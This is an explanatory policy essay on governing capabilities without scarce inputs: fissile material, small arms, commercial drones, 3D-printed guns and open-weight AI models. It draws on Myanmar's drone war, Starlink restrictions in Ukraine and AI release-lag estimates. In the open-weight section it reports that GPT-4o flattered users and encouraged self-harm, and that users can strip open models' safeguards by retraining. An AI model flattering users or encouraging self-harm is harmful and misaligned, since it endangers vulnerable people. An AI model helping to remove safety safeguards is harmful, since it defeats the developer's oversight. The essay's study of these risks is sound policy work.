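# Governing harmful capabilities that have no scarce input to control

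## What it means for a harmful capability to have no scarce input

Supply-side control means keeping people from obtaining a dangerous capability, rather than policing its use or limiting the damage afterwards. It works best where the capability depends on a scarce input: a material, part, tool, service or skill that few suppliers can provide. Scarcity creates a chokepoint, a place in the supply chain where a few actors can deny the input to everyone else. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a capability that depends on a scarce input. Small arms, 3D-printed guns, armed commercial drones and downloadable AI models are harder to govern because they have no such input, or are losing the ones they had, so reducing their harm requires finding other places to act.

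### The nuclear case

Every nuclear explosive needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in practice almost always highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes heavy industry. Friess, Kütt and colleagues, in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, trace both back to natural uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, typically with gas centrifuges, and it usually exceeds 90 per cent in weapon-grade uranium. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the spent fuel.

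The world holds plenty of fissile material. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from an international panel of independent experts, puts the total at the start of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, so the plutonium alone amounts to some 71,000 significant quantities. Fissile material is still scarce because it has so few holders. About 1,100 tonnes of the highly enriched uranium are in weapons or in stocks available to weapon programmes. Countries without nuclear weapons hold about 4 tonnes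 in total, all under international safeguards.

Few states can enrich uranium. *World nuclear forces*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 23 significant enrichment plants in 14 states in 2025, 19 of them operating. Such plants are also hard to hide. North Korea began a new building at its Yongbyon nuclear complex in December 2024, and by June 2025 analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, had located it on satellite images. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Kim Jong Un toured a centrifuge hall whose layout was consistent with what the IAEA had observed of the building. An analysis summarised in Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC* estimated that the hall held about 9,184 centrifuges.

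Outsiders watched the building go up, but that did not stop North Korea from finishing it. Even in the model case, then, scarcity did not ensure prevention, though it gave outsiders about a year's notice and a decent estimate of capacity. Inspectors also have to keep watching lawful plants, since every state with a civil nuclear industry has some ability to make weapon material, as Friess and colleagues point out. Still, this is far more warning than anyone gets when a stranger downloads a file.

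### How scarcity disappears

A capability has no scarce input when each thing it requires comes from so many sources that no small group can withhold that input. This happens in three ways. The goods it requires may already be in circulation in huge numbers, so shutting the factories would leave the capability intact. They may have a large lawful market, so denying them to attackers means denying them to everybody. Or the capability may consist of information, which its holder can copy for free and still keep.

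Stocks, markets and information give a government different things to work on. A stock shrinks only through wear, collection and confiscation. A market has sellers, whom a regulator can license or question. A government has one good opportunity to control information, before someone publishes it, and can do very little afterwards. Small arms are the clearest example of a stock, drones of a market and AI models of information. A printed gun depends on both a market and information, in the form of a file.

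### Small arms

Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* estimates that the world had more than one billion firearms in 2017. Civilians owned 857 million, up from 650 million in 2006, while armies had 133 million and police forces 23 million. A gun kept clean and dry works for decades, so a halt to production would take a generation or more to have much effect, and illegal buyers could draw on the existing stock in the meantime.

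People also make guns outside the arms industry, using anything from hand tools to computer-controlled machines. Vecchioni (2024), in *Unregulated Production*, surveyed governments about these weapons. Of the 80 states that replied, 58 reported that such guns were being used or made on their territory. More than half of the UN's members did not reply, so the proportion may not hold worldwide, but the replies came from every region.

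### Commercial drones

Armed groups buy the same drones as farmers, surveyors, film crews and hobbyists. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) found that such groups get their aircraft mainly from commercial sources. Rules on military exports do little about these purchases. The problem is diversion, the movement of a lawfully supplied item to an unauthorized user or use, and it can happen at any point after an ordinary sale.

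Most of these groups have used drones for surveillance and reconnaissance, which ranked first among the twelve kinds of use in the UN study. Few of the responding states had observed an armed drone themselves. These findings come from a small number of governments (21 answered the questions on acquisition and weaponization), but there is also firmer evidence from the field. In February 2017, investigators from Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons in war zones, examined a shop-bought quadcopter that an armed group had altered to drop an explosive.

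Insurgents without air forces improvised the practice, and regular armies adopted it during the war in Ukraine. The large militaries on both sides now routinely fly FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera and that are cheap enough to expend in a single attack. Demand for parts has grown as drone use has spread.

### Open-weight models

An AI model's weights are the numbers its training produced, and whoever has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update, GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively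 and to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because every other copy would still work if the company took down its own.

Releasing a model's weights also ends the developer's supervision of how it is used. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, check who its customers are and cut them off. Casper and colleagues explain that users of an open model can switch off any filter that sits outside the model and undo the safeguards inside it with further training. Their clearest example of harm is that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

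The computers that train a leading model are expensive, and few firms own enough of them. But Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that compressed versions of many models run on consumer hardware, and that the hosting site Hugging Face carried more than two million public models by 2025. So a user can run a published model without the scarce inputs needed to make it.

Open models are also not far behind closed ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best closed models lead the best open ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a narrower test from August 2025, in which gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons risk. A developer that discovers a serious danger after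 releasing an open model has to rely on measures outside the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that once a released model crosses a red line, mitigation moves to the wider ecosystem.

### 3D-printed guns

A printed gun starts from a design file, the digital blueprint a 3D printer uses to make an object. The file is information and the printer is a consumer product. A gun made this way is a privately made firearm, often called a ghost gun, made outside any licensed factory and usually without a serial number. Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, produced the first printed gun in 2013, a single-shot pistol called the Liberator with 15 of its 16 parts printed. RSIS's *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, by an analyst at a Singapore school of international studies, reports that police forces test-fired the Liberator and judged it potentially lethal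 despite its limitations.

Later designs are better weapons. Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, collected 186 cases from police and media reports between 2014 and August 2023 and sorted the guns by construction:

- Fully printed guns, such as the Liberator, are plastic apart from minor pieces. They are the least reliable, and they turned up in only 14 cases.
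- Hybrid guns combine printed parts with metal parts that no law regulates. They appeared in 64 cases, 46 of them involving one design, the FGC-9, whose creator meant it to defeat European gun laws.
- Parts-kit guns have a printed frame or receiver, the body of the weapon, and take their other main components from factory-made firearms. They can perform as well as a conventional gun, and they were the most common type, with 87 cases.

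Local law explains much of the variation in which guns people build. In the United States, the frame or receiver is the only component that must carry a serial number, and most of the parts-kit guns came from there. Countries such as Germany and Switzerland also control barrels and other essential parts, and hybrids made up the majority in Europe and Oceania. Controls on parts therefore still have an effect, though much of it has been to steer designers towards different designs. *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports a strong shift towards designs that need no regulated component.

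Printed guns are still not a leading cause of death. In 164 of the 186 cases, police had seized items that nobody was reported to have fired, and only eight cases involved a shot. RSIS stresses that making a working weapon still takes considerable time and skill. Some of the evidence is also unreliable. The same analysis describes the 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, as the first terrorist attack with partly printed guns, but Schaufelbühl and colleagues found that early reports saying this were untrue and that news outlets had since changed them.

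### From acquisition to harm

The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism divides the misuse of drones into acquisition, weaponization and deployment, and identifies points in each stage where a government could intervene. With small changes, the same stages apply to guns, files and model weights. Somebody obtains the item and may adapt it, by assembling the gun, arming the drone or retraining the model. They then use it, which may or may not cause harm. When the capability is information, there is an earlier stage in which somebody decides to publish it.

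| Lever | Where it acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release decision | Before acquisition | A developer keeps a model's weights private |
| Design bans and blocking | Acquisition and adaptation | A law forbids sharing gun files, or software stops a printer from making gun parts |
| Seller rules and end-use control | Acquisition | A dealer checks who is placing a bulk order for drone parts |
| Norms and agreements | The decision to use | Governments agree to limits on attacks with armed drones |
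| Defences | Use and harm | A city protects an airport against drones, or a software firm repairs a flaw before attackers find it |
| Tracing | After harm | Investigators link a recovered weapon to its maker |

An end-use control is a rule that can apply to any lawful good, depending on who will use it and for what. It suits products that are too useful to ban. Tracing aims at attribution, which means identifying the person or group responsible. It comes last in the chain, but it can have an effect earlier if it deters people who expect investigators to find them.

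Nuclear policy concentrates mostly on acquisition, because that is where a scarce input can be controlled. When no input is scarce, early controls become more burdensome, because they restrict every lawful buyer in order to inconvenience a few dangerous ones, who can often go elsewhere. Defences and tracing burden lawful users less, but they leave much less room for error because they come into play only when an attack is under way or over.

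### Where weapons and AI models differ

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual objections to the comparison are that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is intangible and hard to monitor, that progress is very fast, and that private companies lead it. Published weights also have no direct nuclear parallel. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) identifies the speed of diffusion as the main difference and suggests that traditional treaties may be too slow. Hatz still defends the comparison because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a useful lesson. That seems right, and it also applies to comparisons with guns and drones, which spread in similar ways to open models but differ from them in most other respects.

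The first difference is that a rifle has only a handful of uses, while a model that can help an intruder write malicious code can also write payroll software, translate and tutor. Restricting the model therefore sacrifices far more benefits, and some countries lose more than others. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with the specialised processors that AI needs. For many of the rest, downloading someone else's weights is one of the few practical ways to control their own AI system.

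Models also improve quickly. A rule about rifles can stand for decades because a rifle from 1960 is about as dangerous today as when it was made, but a judgement about a model can become outdated within months as rivals publish something stronger. The *International AI Safety Report* therefore considers marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools.

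A model that finds a flaw in a program can also help defenders repair it, and attackers can't exploit the flaw once it is repaired. A gun, by contrast, protects its owner mainly by threatening somebody else. The model's offensive and defensive abilities are hard to separate. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether developers can filter offensive hacking out of a model's training data without losing defensive skill too. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on who gets the model first and how fast defenders fix the flaws it finds.

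Finally, policies differ in how much failure is acceptable. One stolen nuclear weapon could destroy a city, so nuclear controls have to work nearly every time. Gun policy can succeed by reducing shootings, even if thousands of illegal guns remain. An open-weight model might resemble either case, depending on the worst thing it enables a person to do. Developers have to estimate this before release, when they know least about how people will use the model.

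## Checking whether some input is still scarce

A capability that looks impossible to restrict can still depend on a scarce input. Someone who prints a gun at home doesn't need a licensed factory but still needs cartridges. A drone built from hobby parts may rely on a single company's satellites to fly far behind the front line. Before giving up on supply-side control, a government should check whether each input is scarce.

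### How the check works

The first step is to list everything a person needs between deciding to cause harm and causing it: information, materials, parts, tools, skill and outside services. Services are easy to forget because nobody has to smuggle them. But they are useful to anyone trying to restrict access, because a supplier can withdraw a service after selling it. A satellite company can disconnect a terminal its owner has used for years, while stopping a shipment of motors at customs doesn't affect the motors that arrived last year.

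The next step is to find out, for each input, who supplies it, what could replace it and how long the switch would take. Having few suppliers isn't enough to make an input a chokepoint, because if something nearly as good is easy to get, the suppliers have little power to keep the capability from anyone.

The answers also have to be combined, since people can usually reach the same result in several ways. Suppose a government cuts off the supply of two parts of a weapon, and builders need three months to replace one and eight months to replace the other. If they work on both at once, that design is out of reach for eight months. But if another design uses neither part and takes two months to learn, the government has gained only two months. The total delay is that of the fastest design, where each design takes as long as its slowest replacement. The most valuable inputs to control are therefore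 the ones that every design needs.

UN member states set up an expert group in 2024 to study new small arms technology. In *Technological Developments in Small Arms*, Nicolin, Domit and colleagues propose that the group discuss which stages of 3D printing and home production offer the most realistic points for intervention.

For guns, drones and AI models, the check gives roughly these answers:

| Input | Who supplies it | What can replace it | How quickly |
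|---|---|---|---|
| Published design files and model weights | Anyone with a copy | Another copy | At once |
| Gun barrels and other pressure-bearing parts | Licensed makers, where the law covers these parts | Designs that use unregulated metal | At once, since the designs exist |
| Ammunition | Factories and dealers | Reloaded or home-made rounds | Unclear, as data are scarce |
| Drone motors, batteries and electronics | Mainly Chinese manufacturers, through many resellers | Other resellers and other countries | Months, at a higher price |
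| Satellite link for long-range drones | SpaceX | Other radio links and more autonomous drones | Years for a full replacement |
| Hardware to run the largest open models | Cloud companies and owners of data centres | Smaller or compressed models | At once, with weaker results |
| Biological materials | Specialist firms, including those that make DNA to order | A firm that does not check its orders | Depends on how many firms check |

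### Printed guns

Printing a gun takes less skill than it used to, although RSIS still rates the skill required as a real obstacle. Nicolin and colleagues report that recent designs come with step-by-step instructions of unprecedented detail, which have substantially lowered the technical barriers.

Pressure-bearing parts, such as the barrel, have to contain the force of a shot, which printed plastic does badly. These parts would be a good chokepoint if builders had to buy them from gun makers, but hybrid designs use ordinary metal components instead. A government that wanted to keep those components from builders would have to police much of the hardware trade. Legal definitions leave another gap. According to Nicolin and colleagues, partly finished receivers and kits often fall outside the rules on gun manufacture, so their makers may not need a licence or have to add a serial number. A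 legislature can close that gap, but doing so would not stop builders who can use a hybrid design.

Ammunition is a stronger candidate for a scarce input. *The growing and multifaceted global threat of privately made … small arms* (Small Arms Survey, Instituto Sou da Paz and UNIDIR, 2024) reports that private gun makers tend to choose a calibre that suits the factory-made cartridges they can get locally. They adapt the gun to the ammunition because the gun is easier to change.

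Some people, however, reload spent cartridges or make crude rounds of their own, and a few are trying to develop printed ammunition. Police in Europe have recovered casings sold for home loading at crime scenes, and Caribbean authorities have seized loading equipment. Nobody knows how common the practice is. The European and Caribbean findings rely on images in which reloaded cartridges look the same as new ones, so they probably leave out many cases.

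Another advantage of controlling ammunition rather than barrels is that nearly every kind of illegal gun needs it. A criminal who can't get a printed gun may turn to a converted one, such as a blank-firing pistol altered to shoot real bullets. Dutch police estimate that about 40 per cent of the 5,000 firearms they seize each year are converted or modified. Stopping all gun printing would not affect those guns, but tighter control of cartridges would affect most of them.

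How much ammunition controls would achieve depends on the country and the user. Cartridges aren't scarce where any adult can buy them over the counter. A person planning a single attack needs only a few rounds, which may already be in a relative's cupboard, whereas a gang or a rebel army needs a steady supply. Controls should therefore do more against sustained violence than against a lone attacker.

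Evidence from Myanmar gives this some support. Armed groups there have been fighting the military since it seized power in February 2021, and many make their own weapons. Even so, *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) describes the lack of small arms and ammunition as the biggest early problem for the new groups. Their key source of cartridges was older ethnic armies along the Chinese border. China later pressed those armies to cut the supply, and by 2025 the resistance faced severe shortages.

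### Drones in Myanmar

In the same war, there was a well-documented attempt to cut rebels off from commercial drones. The rebels had no aircraft, so they altered drones made for farming and photography and later built their own from parts on general sale. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread to widely available commercial components, open-source knowledge, networks for sharing it and improvised production. Most of the equipment came from China, so Chinese export policy was the obvious place to look for a chokepoint.

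Much of the evidence comes from ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), by Su Mon Thant. ACLED is a research group that logs political violence event by event, and the paper combines its data with 17 interviews, including some with resistance members and with soldiers who had joined the civil disobedience movement. From December 2021 to mid-2025, ACLED recorded more than 2,100 drone strike events by the resistance in over 600 places. Drone use was heaviest during Operation 1027, an offensive that three ethnic armies launched in late 2023. Arnold reports that the armies had spent months buying drones in bulk from Chinese commercial outlets, and that they probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs.

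In response, the military began in 2024 to distribute better jammers in bulk, many of them Russian or Chinese. A jammer breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, after which the drone may crash, fly home or hover until its battery runs out. In September 2024 a deputy minister asked China to block exports of drone parts and other dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to the resistance. China began to clamp down in November. The junta also reportedly ordered the arrest of people selling or importing such goods inside Myanmar.

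ACLED recorded over 130 drone strike events by Myanmar's resistance in January 2024 and fewer than 40 in February 2025, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). Over the same period, the military's monthly count rose from five or six to nearly 50.

Resistance drone strikes had been falling since early 2024, but China didn't tighten its export controls until November. The controls may have deepened the decline or prevented a recovery, but something else must have started it. Jammers are a likely cause. ACLED found them at almost all of the military's major bases, and the upgraded ones covered more frequencies than most resistance drones could use. One small group in the Sagaing region went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jammers.

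The war was changing in other ways too. Arnold thinks the resistance had grown complacent and stopped developing its drones. By the end of 2024 the three armies behind Operation 1027 had taken nearly all of their home territory and didn't advance into the centre of the country, so they would have had fewer bases to bomb even if nothing else had changed.

ACLED's counting rules also make the trend harder to interpret. ACLED counts several strikes on one place in one day as a single event, and it records strikes during a ground battle as part of the battle. Resistance forces spent much of 2024 besieging towns and bases, often with drones. ACLED may therefore have recorded some of their drone strikes under battles, in which case drone use fell less than the monthly figures suggest.

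Even perfect records would not show how much of the decline was due to jamming and how much to export controls, because their effects multiply. In an invented example, export controls raise the price of a drone from $3,000 to $6,250, so a group with $25,000 can buy four instead of eight. Jamming cuts the number of flights a drone lasts from ten to five. Together, the two measures reduce the group from 80 flights to 20. If the price rises first, it accounts for 40 of the 60 lost flights and jamming for 20. If jamming starts first, the shares are reversed, and both calculations are correct.

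The two prices in that example come from one expert's estimate. The expert told ACLED that an agricultural drone of the kind the resistance uses in combat cost the equivalent of about $3,000 in 2023 and around $6,250 in 2025. Export rules were only part of the reason for the increase. China had also closed some of its land crossings with Myanmar, which forced buyers onto longer and more expensive routes. The expert also listed inflation and the fall of Myanmar's currency.

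Buyers adapted within months. Zachary Abuza, who studies South-East Asian insurgencies at the National War College in Washington, told DW in July 2025 that resistance groups were buying parts instead of whole drones, looking for suppliers outside China, and had people searching the electronics malls of southern China for components. He thought China had slowed their purchases but "certainly didn't stop" them. A drone commander in Karenni state, known as 3D, said the controls had made it "really, really hard" to buy or build more. Both could be right, because rebels can make an airframe from plastic or plywood and print other pieces, but they still have to buy most of the electronics. Switching to parts probably took more time and skilled labour, which a large group could spare more easily than a small one.

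Forces that lost the use of drones sometimes still won battles. During the siege of Falam, a town in Chin state, the military kept its jammers running and bombed from jets, so the attackers used small arms to take the military's last base there. A restriction can achieve its aim of reducing drone strikes without changing who wins.

Arnold reports that China, by contrast, supplies Russia with drone components en masse, for a war in which the two sides have deployed millions of drones, generally built from commercially available parts. Ukraine depends on NATO countries to help keep up its own supply. Both armies therefore have state backing that Myanmar's rebels lack, and a state can pay for new factories when a supplier cuts it off. Figures for local production can still mislead, because a country may assemble all its drones at home with imported motors and batteries, so measuring its exposure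 requires counting the imported parts.

### Satellite links in Ukraine

A drone that flies far beyond the front needs a long-range connection, which SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, provides through a small terminal. Starlink has never officially been on sale in Russia, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes reports from 2024 that Russian troops were using terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that by January 2026 Russian developers were fitting terminals to drones at scale, threatening Ukrainian supply lines well behind the front.

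SpaceX and Ukraine cut them off in the first days of February 2026. According to Khimich's *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (2026), Ukraine compiles a list of authorised terminals, and SpaceX blocks every other terminal in the country. Civilians can register theirs at post offices and public service centres. SpaceX also imposed a speed limit, so that a terminal on a fast-moving drone would lose its connection. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) adds that Ukraine's own military terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's separate service for government customers.

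The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian logistics, and OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, reported worse communications among Russian units. BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) described growing evidence that the cut-off had hampered the Russian advance. Ukraine then made its largest gains on its own territory in more than two years, according to Semafor, though Russia's loss of Starlink may not have been the only reason.

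By the summer Russia had found ways to regain access to Starlink. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026) lists the cases. In late June Ukraine's security service reported eight suspected agents who had registered terminals in their own names. On 24 July it announced that it had broken up a network that had activated 76 terminals with fake passports and the help of an unwitting postal worker. The next day it detained a man in Dnipro whom it accused of verifying more than 1,000 terminals through straw buyers.

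Khimich concludes that a service open to civilians on a mass scale can't reliably keep hostile users out, so a government must either restrict civilian purchases or accept some abuse. Kuragina (2026), in *Tethered to Starlink*, estimates that Ukraine had around 200,000 terminals by autumn 2025, with tens of thousands more arriving each month a year later. A thousand fraudulent registrations would be easy to miss because they would make up only half a per cent of the 2025 total.

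But denying access can be worthwhile even when it is unreliable. Russia had to recruit people and risk their arrest to recover what it had previously got through simple smuggling. When investigators uncovered the Dnipro scheme, Ukraine's security service, the SSU, blocked all the terminals the suspect had registered, which no government could do with rifles or downloaded models.

Ukraine lost part of the same service on the morning of 14 October 2026, when its drones began losing their Starshield connections at speeds above 160 kilometres per hour. Meduza reports that the limit fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and then rose again. A slower drone is easier to shoot down, and one commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

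A project that tracks the war from open sources recorded 71 per cent fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the previous month's daily average. This drop is easier to interpret than the decline in Myanmar, where conditions shifted over a year, because it was so sudden. But the figure covers only one day, before Ukrainian units had a chance to adjust. They soon began testing how fast they could fly without losing the signal, and changed their tactics to match.

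SpaceX's restrictions ended on 24 October, but on 12 November President Volodymyr Zelensky said they were back along the entire front line. Kuragina estimates that Ukraine would need years to build an independent satellite network. Combining other communication links with more autonomous drones is more realistic, though not a full substitute.

### Large models and physical materials

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the remaining inputs are hardware, skill and whatever the user needs to turn the model's output into harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so well-resourced actors pose most of the risk of malicious adaptation at the frontier. Hardware is therefore a partial chokepoint, which holds back an amateur working alone much more than a government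 or a rich criminal organisation.

The need for hardware and skill is a weaker limit on misuse because users can switch to a smaller or compressed model or rent processors by the hour, and because only one capable team has to do the difficult work. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. It warns that the better-equipped groups can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. Printed guns spread in the same way, since a few people design them and many more print them. Checking for scarce skill therefore includes checking whether even one person who has it is willing to share the product.

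The check has to cover each serious misuse separately, because one misuse of a model's weights may require no scarce input while another requires several. Malicious code, a fraudulent message or a piece of propaganda is ready to use as soon as the model has written it. A biological or chemical weapon also requires physical ingredients, equipment and somebody able to work with them, and a model can supply only advice.

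For biology, the framework mentions one such control, mandatory checks by DNA providers on the sequences their customers order. This would restrict a material that the user still has to obtain, rather than the model. Coverage matters because a determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't check orders. A rule that covers every supplier could create a chokepoint where voluntary checks by most of them would not.

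### What a chokepoint can achieve, and for whom

A government that controls one of these inputs can make a capability more expensive, slow its users down or force them to accept something worse, but it can't prevent the capability outright. The value of a delay depends on what the government does with the time. Myanmar's military used the time well for its own purposes. It had already bought an initial batch of 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China in mid-2024, and it then put tens of thousands of new conscripts into its 2025 offensives. Export controls alone would probably have achieved far less, since the resistance was already finding new suppliers.

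Whoever controls a chokepoint also decides whom to use it against. China restricted drones for the resistance while selling them to the military, which it feared might collapse and take Chinese investments with it. The restrictions shifted the advantage from the resistance to the military, which was bombing villages. If they were meant to reduce harm from drones, they worked poorly. By May 2025, the military's drone strikes had killed at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians, according to ACLED.

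It isn't clear who controls Starlink. SpaceX operates the network, Ukraine decides which terminals may connect, and the US government is the main customer for the military service. *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (Meduza, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the October restrictions came from the White House. One senior official said the president had not given the order, and nobody has publicly identified who did. Eight months earlier, Ukraine had relied on the same chokepoint to stop Russian drones.

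Using a chokepoint also gives everyone who depends on it a reason to find a way around it. Rebels in Myanmar began to do so within months of China's restrictions, because many sellers supply drone parts. Ukraine will need much longer to replace a satellite network, and until it does, Washington can repeat what it did in October.

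## Estimating how fast the capability will spread

A government facing a capability with no scarce input has to estimate how long the people it worries about will take to obtain the capability, and how much longer it will be before some of them use it. AI researchers have measured the first delay closely. The best evidence on the second comes from drones and printed guns, which people have had more time to misuse.

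### The frontier and a fixed level of capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the best that anyone can build at a given moment. A fixed-capability target is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, that stays the same as the frontier advances.

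Training the best model in the world costs more every year, so only a few companies can do it and a government can keep track of them. But once somebody has reached a given level of capability, reaching it again gets cheaper, because chips do more work per dollar, developers find training methods that need less computation, and latecomers can learn from whoever got there first. One way they can learn is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recounts an allegation by the White House science adviser that the Chinese company Moonshot AI built its Kimi K3 model by distilling one of Anthropic's models on an industrial scale.

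Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by tracking large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. Toner thinks AI is heading this way, because a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, even if newer models are far more capable.

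### How long a falling cost takes to reach an attacker

Suppose the first developer spends C to reach some dangerous level, and the cost of reaching it again falls by a factor of k every year. After t years the cost is C divided by k to the power t. An actor with a budget of b can afford it once that figure has fallen to b, which happens after

t = ln(C/b) / ln(k)

years. Take a capability that first cost $100 million and an actor with $10,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes 8.4 years if it falls threefold a year and four years if it falls tenfold. Both rates are assumptions chosen for illustration. Richer actors wait less:

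| Budget | Wait if the cost falls threefold a year | Wait if it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 4 years |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a tenfold error in the budget shifts the estimate by only about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. For the poorest actor, choosing the wrong rate shifts it by more than four years.

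All of this assumes that the actor has to train a model. Once a developer openly releases a model with the capability, nobody has to train one, and the wait shrinks to the release lag, the time between the first model with the capability and the first open-weight model with it. If the lag is four months, the actor with $10,000 waits four months instead of 8.4 years. A single developer can cause this without anyone else's consent. The formula therefore applies only if every capable developer keeps its weights private and nobody steals them.

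The remaining cost is running the model, which can be very low. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared prices on hacking tasks that two models both solved every time. Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which an open model called GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing. Hardware doesn't hold people back for long either. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

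### How far open models trail closed ones

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models between two and seven months behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3 shows how much the estimated gap depends on what is measured.

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised its weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, and that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Those estimates compare countries, as does Epoch AI's, which puts the average American lead over China since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a composite of many benchmarks and found that K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its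 weights came out. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, suspected that K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice, and guessed that it was six months behind, and at least four.

K3's coding scores were a poor guide to its hacking ability, which was clearly weaker than that of the leading models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

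Even within hacking, the measured gap depends on the type of test. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on 70 short tasks, but only one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. AISI therefore gives the gap as a range of four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a different index and on GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

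The lag also depends on when it is measured. An open model's lag is shortest on the day of its release, then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka reports both figures, while Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in a period. If a new leading open model appeared every 100 days and always started 64 days behind, the daily average would be 114 days. For planning, the release-day lag is the shortest warning anyone gets, because closed models reached the new model's lesser abilities earlier and so gave more warning of them.

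Epoch estimates that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the average would be six months. Neither rule is wrong, but a government that wants to be ready in time should plan on four months.

A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person. By this measure, open models were about 4.4 months behind closed models. The task length that closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). If the doubling time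 fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long, and defenders would have the same amount of time to prepare for a much larger increase in ability.

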